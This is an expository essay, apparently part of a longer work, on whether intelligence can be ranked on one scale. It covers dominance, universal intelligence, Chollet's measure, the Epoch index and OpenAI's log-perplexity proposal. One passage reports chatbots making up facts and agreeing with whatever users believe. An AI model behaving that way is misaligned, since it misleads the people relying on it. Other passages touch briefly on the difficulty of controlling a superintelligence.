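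Miikkulainen, a computer scientist who co-wrote another reply to the review, doubts that the cultural account is much use. In his view, a good theory should explain general intelligence in every species that has it and predict when we could build it into machines.

The most plausible reading is probably that a modest change in the brain made people much better at learning from one another, and the rest of the human advantage came from culture built up over many generations. If so, small changes in design can still have enormous effects, as the ladder's defenders think, but they do so through groups. A machine that passed everything it learned to thousands of copies might gain in the same way. Yudkowsky's line doesn't obviously account for such gains, because each point on it represents a single mind.

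## The objection that intelligence has many dimensions

Even animals can be ranked only roughly by intelligence, and the ranking doesn't reliably predict which species will do better at a given task. The technology writer Kevin Kelly went further in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (in the online magazine Backchannel, April 2017), arguing that intelligence is not a single dimension and that "smarter than humans" is therefore "a meaningless concept".

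### Kelly's first two heresies

The essay sets five "heresies" against five assumptions that Kelly found behind the fear of superhuman AI. The first two are about the shape of intelligence. (The others are about the cost of copying human thought, the limits of intelligence and its part in progress.)

Kelly first objects to the line used to rank intelligence in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He thinks it treats intelligence like loudness, which makes it easy to imagine increasing it until a machine is far above us. He considers a symphony a better comparison, because it also varies in pitch, melody and tempo. If the line were right, Kelly argues, we should be able to rank animals as different as a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale, but there is no scientific evidence of such an order. Researchers had found a rough order among primates when Kelly wrote, but it doesn't show how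 an octopus compares with a blue whale.

He adds that some minds we think of as simple already beat us at something. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, and a calculator is a genius at arithmetic. (The squirrel calls for the same caution as the food-storing birds.)

Kelly's second heresy is that humans don't have general-purpose minds, and that AIs won't either. Human intelligence evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, so he places it in a corner of the space of possible minds, not at the centre. He also thinks minds are subject to the engineering rule that you can't optimise everything at once. A mind built to do everything would be like a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs only passably.

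From this he predicts that AIs will beat us at many kinds of thinking, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares them to physical machines. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun us, lift more and cut more precisely, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

This prediction is hard to reconcile with the first heresy. Kelly needs a clear idea of what it would mean for one entity to do everything better than us in order to deny that it will happen, and that idea is a good sense of "smarter than humans". The phrase therefore has a meaning, even if no such entity ever exists.

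### The trouble with the human standard

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the fullest recent version of the objection in a paper that appeared in February 2026. They reject what they call the linear model, the view that we can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. Some claims about how fast AI improves depend on this model, although the model itself isn't about speed. Intelligence can't grow exponentially if the vertical axis of the graph has no order.

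They begin with the human standard, which they call shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled. The history of chess illustrates the shifting. This is the easiest of the three problems to fix, since testers can choose a standard and keep to it.

Vagueness is harder to fix. To score general intelligence, someone would have to divide thinking into types of task, decide how much each type matters, test a mind on all of them and combine the results. The formula could include a heavy penalty for doing very badly at something important. Suppose one such formula, Model X, gives a machine an intelligence of 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

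Critics call the human standard unprincipled because every mind has blind spots, including ours. People learn to speak easily, but they find abstract logic hard, read slowly and can keep only a few things in mind at once. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, so critics ask why they aren't the standard. One answer is that people want to know whether a machine could replace them, but this practical reason doesn't make human strengths the measure of intelligence in general.

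Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a single general ability lies behind good performance everywhere. If one did, testers could try to measure it, which would solve much of the problem. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thought people have a set of more specific abilities. Picking out objects in a cluttered room, for instance, takes very complex processing, but there is no obvious reason to group it with solving verbal puzzles. Yet a definition of general intelligence that excludes vision would omit a large part of what most people's minds do.

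The claim that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people is overstated, given the general factor in human test scores. But a correlation among people needn't hold among machines. Language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, but we can't infer from this that they can do a physical task such as loading a dishwasher.

### Goals and environments without a list

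Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A mind is more general if it can achieve more kinds of goal in more kinds of environment. Comparing minds overall requires choosing how much weight to give each kind of goal and environment, and nobody has a definitive list of these kinds.

Humans do badly in most of the universe, including the deep sea and the centre of a star. We can't detect electric fields in water, or hover in place while dodging softballs. If we left a language model's server in a desert without power and called the model stupid, we would be as unfair as a dolphin that judged us by our performance in its environment. An attempt to draw up an unbiased list is either hopeless, in their view, or likely to produce many different composites that are equally plausible. (Formal measures of intelligence do cover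 an enormous range of tasks, but they still need a rule for weighting them.)

This is a strong argument against anyone who claims to have found the single correct score for intelligence. But some ways of weighting abilities still suit a given purpose better than others. A hospital that wants a system to read scans knows which abilities matter, and can rank the candidates without a theory of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept this, since they hold that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments someone cares about. However, the hospital can't use its ranking to predict which system would make the better lawyer.

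### Strange intelligence and savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" instead of placing it on a scale. It is better than people at some things and worse at others, and even within one subject it can combine superhuman insight with errors few people would make. The opposite, "familiar intelligence", is intelligence that resembles ours, and the resemblance comes in degrees. A dog's mind is more familiar than an octopus's, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is stranger than both.

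*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, an AI system that writes and runs programs, which kept proposing invalid positions while working on a problem about chess endgames. It is superhuman at coding and had already imported a chess library that could have checked each position, but it persisted with the failing method. Most people with those tools would have switched methods.

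On the strange-intelligence view, when an image classifier mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle, the error reveals one weakness but doesn't settle how capable the system is in other ways. It is no more damning than our own susceptibility to optical illusions. If intelligence were a single quantity, such a mistake might show that the system was far below us. For the same reason, optimists can't infer broad ability from a high score on one kind of test.

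Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of another philosopher. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, calls today's chatbots "savant systems", because they have extreme abilities alongside deficits that normal adults don't have. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also make up facts and tend to agree with whatever the user already believes. (Many autistic people dislike the term "savant", as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, because others have so often stereotyped them with it.)

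Schneider counts these chatbots as general intelligences because they combine information from many subjects and respond flexibly to new situations. Dogs and octopuses meet that description too. The chatbots aren't what Schneider calls "strict AGI", which would have to behave like a normal human across cognitive tasks.

What Schneider calls the Standard View holds that strict AGI arrives first, superintelligence follows rapidly, and humanity may have a single chance to control it. She shares the worry about control but doubts that strict AGI has to come first. Developers would have to repair a chatbot's weaknesses and also dumb down its strengths to turn it into strict AGI, and it is hard to see why they would do that to satisfy a definition. A savant system could therefore become superintelligent without passing through a humanlike stage, and people waiting for that stage as a warning sign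 would never see it.

This is convincing about humanlike AI, but it doesn't show that AI will skip human level in every sense. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare a single scale of intelligence to a mountain. Every hiker who reaches the summit passes the three-quarter mark, whichever path they take. If such a scale existed, an AI that rose smoothly along it would match humans overall at some point, however odd its mixture of abilities. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel think intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

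Researchers who do expect superintelligence now describe the path in similar terms. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and they expect the first one to be superhuman already on many of them. AI would then reach human level at different times for different abilities, sometimes years apart, rather than passing a single Humanville Station as in Bostrom's train metaphor.

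### A mind that leads under every weighting

The best short answer to Kelly came later in 2017 from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* points out that superintelligence could exist even if all five heresies were true, because a machine only has to outperform us, not think like us or improve without limit.

The reply uses the example of a baseball centre fielder, who has to run, throw, judge pitches, hit accurately and hit hard. These are separate skills, but every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at all of them, and so is clearly the better player. This relation is dominance, which holds when one mind (or player) is at least as good as another at every ability and better at some.

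The table shows the difference this makes, with invented scores on three abilities.

| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Total, equal weights | Total, weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| System A | 95 | 90 | 20 | 68.3 | 49 |
| System B | 95 | 90 | 65 | 83.3 | 76 |

System A, a savant system, leads the person by 68.3 to 60 when the three abilities have equal weights. If the third ability counts for 60% of the total and the other two for 20% each, A gets 0.2 × 95 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.6 × 20 = 49 and falls behind. When the first two abilities have equal weights, A falls behind once the third counts for more than about 45%. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about A, because the question of whether it is smarter than the person has no answer until someone chooses the weights.

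System B leads however anyone chooses them. If the weights are *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, none of them negative and adding up to 1, B's lead over the person is

35*w*₁ + 30*w*₂ + 5*w*₃

This can't be less than 5 points, because every term is positive or zero and the smallest of the three gaps is 5. More complicated formulas give the same winner, as long as a higher score on any ability always raises the total. Model X and Model Y could give B very different totals, but B's total would still be higher than the person's in both.

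The comparison doesn't need a common unit, because dominance only requires a ranking within each ability. We could score the third ability out of ten, or on a logarithmic scale, and B would still be ahead on it.

So the many dimensions of intelligence don't by themselves rule out superintelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as one that greatly exceeds us in "virtually all domains of interest". This is close to dominance, but it requires a larger lead than B's on the third ability.

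The reply supports the claim that a mind far above the human range is possible, but not the claim that the human range is short, because dominance ranks minds without measuring how far apart they are. It also leaves many pairs of minds unranked. B dominates both A and the person, but neither A nor the person dominates the other, so even these three minds don't fit on a single ladder.

A reader raised a further difficulty in a comment on the CITP post. We know pretty well which skills make up centre fielding, but we may not know which ones make up intelligence. Suppose the third ability is two abilities of equal weight, and that B scores 90 on one and 40 on the other, while the person scores 60 on both. B's average across the two is still 65, but B no longer dominates. A finer list of abilities gives people more chances to score higher on at least one, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that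 there is a correct way to draw up the list.

### Whether people will keep some advantages

They reply that a system like B is unlikely. They write that people will probably keep outperforming machines at something "as long as our architecture differs from that of AI", even if the machines are extremely good at what professors and graduate students take pride in. They expect AI to lack some human capacities because its training data and methods are limited and its design differs from ours.

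The objection is stronger when the list of abilities is long. If an AI had an independent 99% chance of beating the best person at each ability, it would have only about a 37% chance of winning at all of 100 abilities (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and almost no chance of winning at all of 1,000. Real abilities aren't independent, since the same training often improves many of them at once, so these figures understate the machine's chances. Still, beating the best person at every ability is a very demanding standard. "Virtually all" is much easier to meet. The imaginary AI would lose at about ten of the 1,000 abilities, and whether that disqualified it would depend on which ten.

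Kelly expected people to keep an advantage because designers face trade-offs. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make a newer, more technical version of this argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that humans only seem general because we can't see our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but ordinary programs play far better than he does, so in their view humans are bad at chess. They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method works best for every problem. A machine with limited energy will do better at a few tasks than if it spread the same energy over an endless number of them.

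Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

They seem right that human abilities cover only a sliver of the space, but that weakens Kelly's prediction, because a machine could then beat us at all of them without being close to fully general. "No free lunch" applies to every possible problem, and most of those are of no interest to anyone. The trade-off also shows only that a specialist should beat a generalist with the same resources. An AI could dominate people without beating every specialised AI, and it can use far more computing power than a brain.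 It could also hand each problem to a specialised part of itself, a design Goldfeder and colleagues recommend. They propose that the field aim for an AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, which is close to dominance except that it allows some time for learning.

Kelly's comparison with physical machines has a similar weakness. He grants that machines together can outdo us physically, even though no single machine does everything a body can do. A group of AIs might likewise outdo us mentally. Genewein and colleagues would count millions of cooperating copies as one superintelligence. For someone worried about jobs or control, it makes little difference whether one mind or many do the work.

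A different architecture is a good reason to expect an AI to have a different pattern of strengths, but not to expect people to be better at anything. System B is far above the person on two abilities and barely above on the third, so its strengths are uneven, but the person has no advantage. Chess programs work very differently from brains, and people have still lost their lead in chess.

Current tests do show that AI has weak spots where people are strong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Oran Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) gave models 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture aren't steaming. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and closely related questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning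 helped much less with perception than with text. The researchers had picked questions that at least one of five earlier models sometimes got wrong, so the exam looked for AI's weak spots and not for people's. Even so, few sighted adults would have much trouble with the mug question.

AI models may fall further short on work that needs judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

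But these gaps may have causes other than architecture. Newsroom America attributes them to reinforcement learning, which has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. *Cognitive Dark Matter* attributes missing abilities to what the training data leaves out. Developers could fix either problem without making AI any more like a brain.

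Some gaps have already closed quickly. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compared two Google models with people on two tests, using the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. Gemini 2.5 Pro was about two standard deviations above the human average in competition mathematics and one below it in visual puzzles. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, was above the human average on both. The comparison covers only two tests, both well-known targets for developers, but on those tests AI went from system A's pattern to system B's in one generation.

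The counter-reply is therefore plausible for the next few years, especially for skills that are hard to grade or that need a body. It is weak as a permanent forecast because it assumes that nobody will find a way to train what AI now lacks.

AI may not need to surpass people on every dimension to matter. Ben Goertzel's 2015 review of Bostrom credits the philosopher David Chalmers with the point that intelligence can be a grab-bag of different capabilities, so long as technology can keep improving some of the key ones. Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and such a machine could start one even if it still made mistakes at other tasks, such as counting mugs.

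## Attempts to measure every mind with one number

Dominance can put a machine above a person without anyone having to choose weights, but it leaves many pairs of minds unranked. A single scale would rank every pair. Theorists have tried to define one mathematically, and statisticians have extracted one from test scores. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another, based on how well an AI model predicts text. To use such a scale as a ladder, we need to know where people fall on it and whether it has a top.

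### An average over every environment

The most ambitious definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They began with an informal idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is anything that answers each action with a new observation and a reward, as a video game does. They turned this into a formula:

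Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each environment is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves its weight. The total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's intelligence.

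Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned 0.8 in the first, 0.4 in the second and a perfect 1 in the third would score 0.1 + 0.0125 + 0.001, or about 0.11. Its perfect result in the most complicated environment contributes less than 1% of that score. Chess against a good opponent takes far more than ten bits to describe, so a program that can only play chess gets almost no credit for it.

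No agent can score above 1 on this scale, because the weights add up to no more than 1. Hutter had already described an agent, AIXI, that would get the highest possible score. AIXI considers every program that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to shorter ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because it would need unlimited computing power.

Nobody knows where people fall on the scale. No program can compute K for every environment, so researchers can only approximate the weights. In *Comparing Humans and AI Agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) ran a small test based on this idea. People and a simple learning program called Q-learning looked for rewards in computer-generated environments, and they got similar scores. This is probably because short, abstract environments give people little chance to use what they know, not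 because Q-learning is as intelligent as a person.

### Why the weights can't be neutral

No agent could beat any other if every possible problem had the same weight, though equal weighting might seem fairer. Suppose a program sees three binary digits and has to guess the fourth. After 0, 0, 0 most of us would guess 0. But exactly one four-digit sequence continues 0, 0, 0 with a 0, and one continues it with a 1. If all sequences count equally, every rule for guessing is right half the time.

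In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), Wolpert and Macready proved that any two programs that search for good solutions do equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem has equal weight and neither program checks the same candidate twice. So one mind can be better than another overall only if some problems count for more than others.

Legg and Hutter's preference for simple environments is sensible, since our world has a lot of regularity. But what counts as simple depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to write the shortest program. For many purposes this hardly matters, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another, so K changes by at most the translator's length. In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, K is in the exponent, so a 100-bit translator could change an environment's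 weight by a factor of 2^100, which is more than 10^30.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can distort the score. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that always does nothing, they constructed a reference machine that favors it. The environment with the most weight on that machine rewards an agent as long as it behaves exactly like the chosen one, and gives zero reward forever after any other action. The agent that does nothing can therefore score almost as high as any agent could. An AIXI designed for one machine can also score close to the minimum on another. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had defined with Legg, is entirely subjective.

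Perhaps nobody would in good faith choose a machine that rewards idleness, and ordinary programming languages might rank the agents we care about in much the same order. No one has proved either claim, and deciding which agents we care about is itself a human choice.

In the same paper, Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently, some environment rewards what the first did and punishes what the second did. A machine therefore can't be superior to us at everything, and can dominate us only on a limited list of abilities, such as the ones people care about. This is consistent with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which mentions "domains of interest".

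### Chollet's measure of learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, drew a similar lesson from the no-free-lunch theorems in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a test makes sense only relative to a stated range of tasks, and that the useful range is the human one. He also separated intelligence from skill, because developers can make a program more skilled by training it on more data. If one program plays a new game well after ten rounds and another needs ten million, they may end up equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently.

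Chollet's measure is this efficiency, averaged over a range of tasks. In rough outline, the credit for each task is

difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

Under Chollet's measure, a system scores higher when the task differs greatly from what it practised, and lower when it needed a lot of built-in knowledge or training. To compare people and machines fairly, he proposed tests that rely only on the kind of knowledge people have from early childhood, such as that objects persist and can be counted. He built one from small grids of coloured squares, where the test-taker has to work out a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3, a later version of that test, uses puzzle games that come without explanations.

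ARC Prize recruited people to play ARC-AGI-3 and counted their moves, so we know where humans fall on its scale. A model can do better than the median player by using fewer actions, but only until it finds the shortest possible solution to each level. An actual test of this kind therefore has an upper limit, even if learning in general doesn't. Because the tasks cover only a human range, we can learn little from the results about a mouse or an octopus. Chollet accepted that limitation, and it matters little for someone interested in whether AI can replace people.

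### General factors in people and in AI models

Psychologists instead looked for a single scale in the data. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Later studies repeatedly found the same positive correlations across very different mental tests. The general factor summarises these correlations in a weighted total, like the one Reader and colleagues calculated for primates.

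If every pair of *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, the best total accounts for a share (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of the differences in scores. With ten tests and a correlation of one third, that share is (1 + 3)/10, or 40%, which is about the usual figure for people. So modest correlations are enough to produce a substantial general factor, though it still leaves more than half of the differences unexplained.

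An IQ score usually comes from a person's rank. Testers compare the person with a sample of people of the same age, then convert the rank to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 130 to 145 are the same size only because testers chose that curve. Ranking also limits the highest possible score, which would be about 195 if testers could rank all eight billion or so people. A machine that beat everybody would be above that limit, and its rank would be the same whether it was slightly or vastly better than the best person.

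Test scores correlate even more strongly among AI models than among people. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that one component captured nearly 80% of the differences between language models on a set of standard benchmarks, and that three captured about 97%. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, described 29 models using three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) rather than one. The number of factors researchers find depends partly on which models and tests they include.

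The correlations are probably strong mainly because larger models with more training are better at nearly everything. A collection of small and large models will therefore show a general factor, just as a collection of children and adults would. The factor can still be useful for forecasting. Some of the forecasts in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) first predicted a model's score on the main component across benchmarks, then used that score to predict how well the model would carry out tasks on its own.

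Finding a single factor among people and another among AIs doesn't establish one scale for both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every person scores 40 points higher on vision than on language, and every AI scores 40 points higher on language than on vision. Within each group, either score determines the other, so one number is enough. But a person with 50 for language and 90 for vision and an AI with 90 for language and 50 for vision can't be ranked without deciding how much weight to give each skill. The example is extreme, though current models do tend to be better with text than with pictures.

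### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known single score for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It borrows a method from educational testing. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* says how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

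Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives OpenAI's o3 a capability of about 147. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and *a* = 0.1, its expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−0.7)), or 67%. GPT-4o, at about 128, should get 23%, and GPT-5, at 150, should get 73%. A future model at 170 would get 95%, and one at 180 would get 98%.

Epoch starts with the benchmark scores and finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together fit them best. This lets it compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks they were tested on. The estimates for older models are imprecise. For example, GPT-3.5 has a score of 119, with an uncertainty range from 104 to 122.

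The scale needs two fixed points, just as Celsius needed freezing and boiling water. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because these values are arbitrary, zero has no meaning, and GPT-5 isn't 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The distances between models also depend on the choice of curve. Under the logistic function, improving from 50% to 73% on the imaginary benchmark is about as large a gain as improving from 95% to 98%. That is reasonable if the last few questions are very hard, but another S-shaped curve could fit the results about as well and space the models differently.

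Epoch found that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years to the end of 2025 as in the two years before, and dated the change to April 2024. It noted that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. Models may well have started to improve faster, but testers were also introducing many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which favour reasoning models. The index can't completely separate the two effects.

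Researchers can place groups of people on Epoch's index alongside AI models by giving them the same benchmarks. The formula sets no maximum score, but a model that answered every question correctly would have no definite score, because any sufficiently high capability would fit its results. Epoch would need harder benchmarks to measure its capability.

### Prediction of text as a yardstick

Benchmarks are collections of tasks that people happened to choose. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed a measure that seems closer to the source of a model's ability. He argued that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a program to compress a very large amount of data.

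Compression and prediction are equivalent, because the better a program predicts text, the fewer bits it needs to store it. If the program assigns the next piece of text a probability of 1/2, it can store that piece in one bit. If it assigns a probability of 1/8, it needs three bits. Pachocki wanted developers to compare their models by this measure and to use it in shared safety standards, including possible limits on how far AI may advance.

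The figure he published is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes the calculation. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in a test passage, we take the probability the model gave to the token that came next, calculate its natural logarithm and change the sign. Log-perplexity is the average of these values over all tokens. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the values would be 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, with an average of 1.03. Lower is better, and a single very low probability can raise the average a lot.

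OpenAI tested its models on a sample of its own computer code that it had kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics". On Raschka's description, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model gave the right token a typical probability of 37% (the geometric mean of the probabilities, e^(−0.99)). That probability is 40% at 0.91 and 47% at 0.76. It would be hard to guess from the small rise from 40% to 47% that the first model is a useful chatbot and the second can solve open problems.

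This scale has a limit, because lower scores are better and log-perplexity can't fall below zero. The real limit is above zero because some tokens, such as the name a programmer picks for a new file, are partly a matter of chance. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) estimated a floor of 1.69 for the text DeepMind trained its models on. Code is much more predictable, so the floor for OpenAI's code must be lower, but nobody has published an estimate of it. A model near that floor would have almost nothing left to learn about predicting the code, but it might still be able to become more capable.

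### The acceleration of 2026

Log-perplexity in OpenAI's data has recently fallen surprisingly fast. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), fitting two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's figure ranges from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

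The slow line is a rough summary. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, as much as the slow rate would produce in three and a half years. Most later models up to the end of 2025 stayed close to GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, even though it came almost three years later. So the record looks like an early drop, a long flat stretch and then a steep fall.

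Much of this may have a mundane explanation. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then in early 2026 applied two years of research and previously unused computing power all at once. If so, the steep fall includes progress delayed during the flat stretch, and the average over both is a better guide to the future. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, log-perplexity fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, or roughly 0.04 a year.

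Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching 0.70 from 0.76 would take about five months at the fast rate, a year and a half at the average rate and almost three years at the slow rate.

Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz considers this possible but unlikely. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. One worry is that newer models have had more training on code, so a test on code would exaggerate their progress.

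Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this on 19 open-weight reasoning models. He measured their log-perplexity on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and his conclusions hardly changed with the set he used. This makes Ord's worry less pressing but doesn't resolve it, because Ivanov couldn't test OpenAI's models, and OpenAI may have increased the share of code in its training data more than others did.

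Average surprise per token is also hard to compare between models, because developers divide text into tokens in different ways. OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose two models each have a total surprise of 100 units on the same passage. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 90, their averages are 1.00 and 1.11, and the second looks worse even though both predicted the passage equally well. Ivanov corrected for this, but Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's graph may not have done so.

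### Kaplan's counterexamples

The most important objection is that log-perplexity, or loss, covers only pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own curve in return, and called loss an excellent research tool. But loss doesn't measure what models learn through reinforcement learning, such as how to solve science problems and write code.

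His evidence is a comparison of loss with an index of overall capability that Anthropic calculates. The table adds Epoch's scores for the same models. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports the figures in the first two columns.

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
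| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but their scores on the two indexes differ by about 20 points, as much as those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 is stronger evidence against Pachocki's proposal, because it predicts text clearly better than o3 but scores much lower on both indexes. Anthropic's models show the first pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

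So two scales with good claims to measure intelligence rank two models in opposite orders. A supporter of log-perplexity could answer that log-perplexity measures a model's underlying intelligence and that reinforcement learning only teaches the model to use it. Pachocki's remark about techniques that harness intelligence suggests something like this view. This is coherent, but someone who wants to know what an AI can do will care about o3's extra 20 points wherever they came from.

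METR has offered a hypothesis that might reconcile the two measures. In a note of 5 December that Techkoll summarises, its researchers point out that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning. A model that gets better at this can score higher on benchmarks while its log-perplexity hardly changes. That would explain o3, and it might also explain why neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows a break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss.

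Ivanov predicted the Epoch scores of his 19 models from log-perplexity and release date, and the fit was good. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about half of the recent progress in these models didn't show up in text prediction. It isn't clear whether the same is true of the leading closed models, and Ivanov doesn't claim that it is.

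Kaplan's other objections concern the use of loss as a limit. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), he warned that developers could make the number look worse without making the model weaker, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Ivanov illustrates the first problem with a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have an infinite log-perplexity on any text containing one, however capable it was otherwise. Anthropic and OpenAI also test on their own private code, so nobody can compare their values directly, only the slopes of their curves.

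### What a given loss means, and where people fall

If everyone agreed to use log-perplexity, we could say that one model is at 0.91 and another at 0.76, but we would still have to try them to find out what they could do. Yudkowsky remarked, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that "Not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. A much earlier contribution to the discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* made the same complaint about another test of text prediction. It said that a model scoring 0.90 on that test was largely useless, and that nothing about a score of 0.80 made it obvious that the model would be useful.

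Pachocki's forecast that models in the range from 0.68 to 0.70 will be "transformative" has the same gap, because it doesn't specify what they will be able to do. The measure still has some value. Among open models, better text prediction has gone with higher benchmark scores, with correlations of about 0.95. But those correlations came from models that people had already tested, so they may not hold for the minds nobody has encountered yet, which a ladder is supposed to cover.

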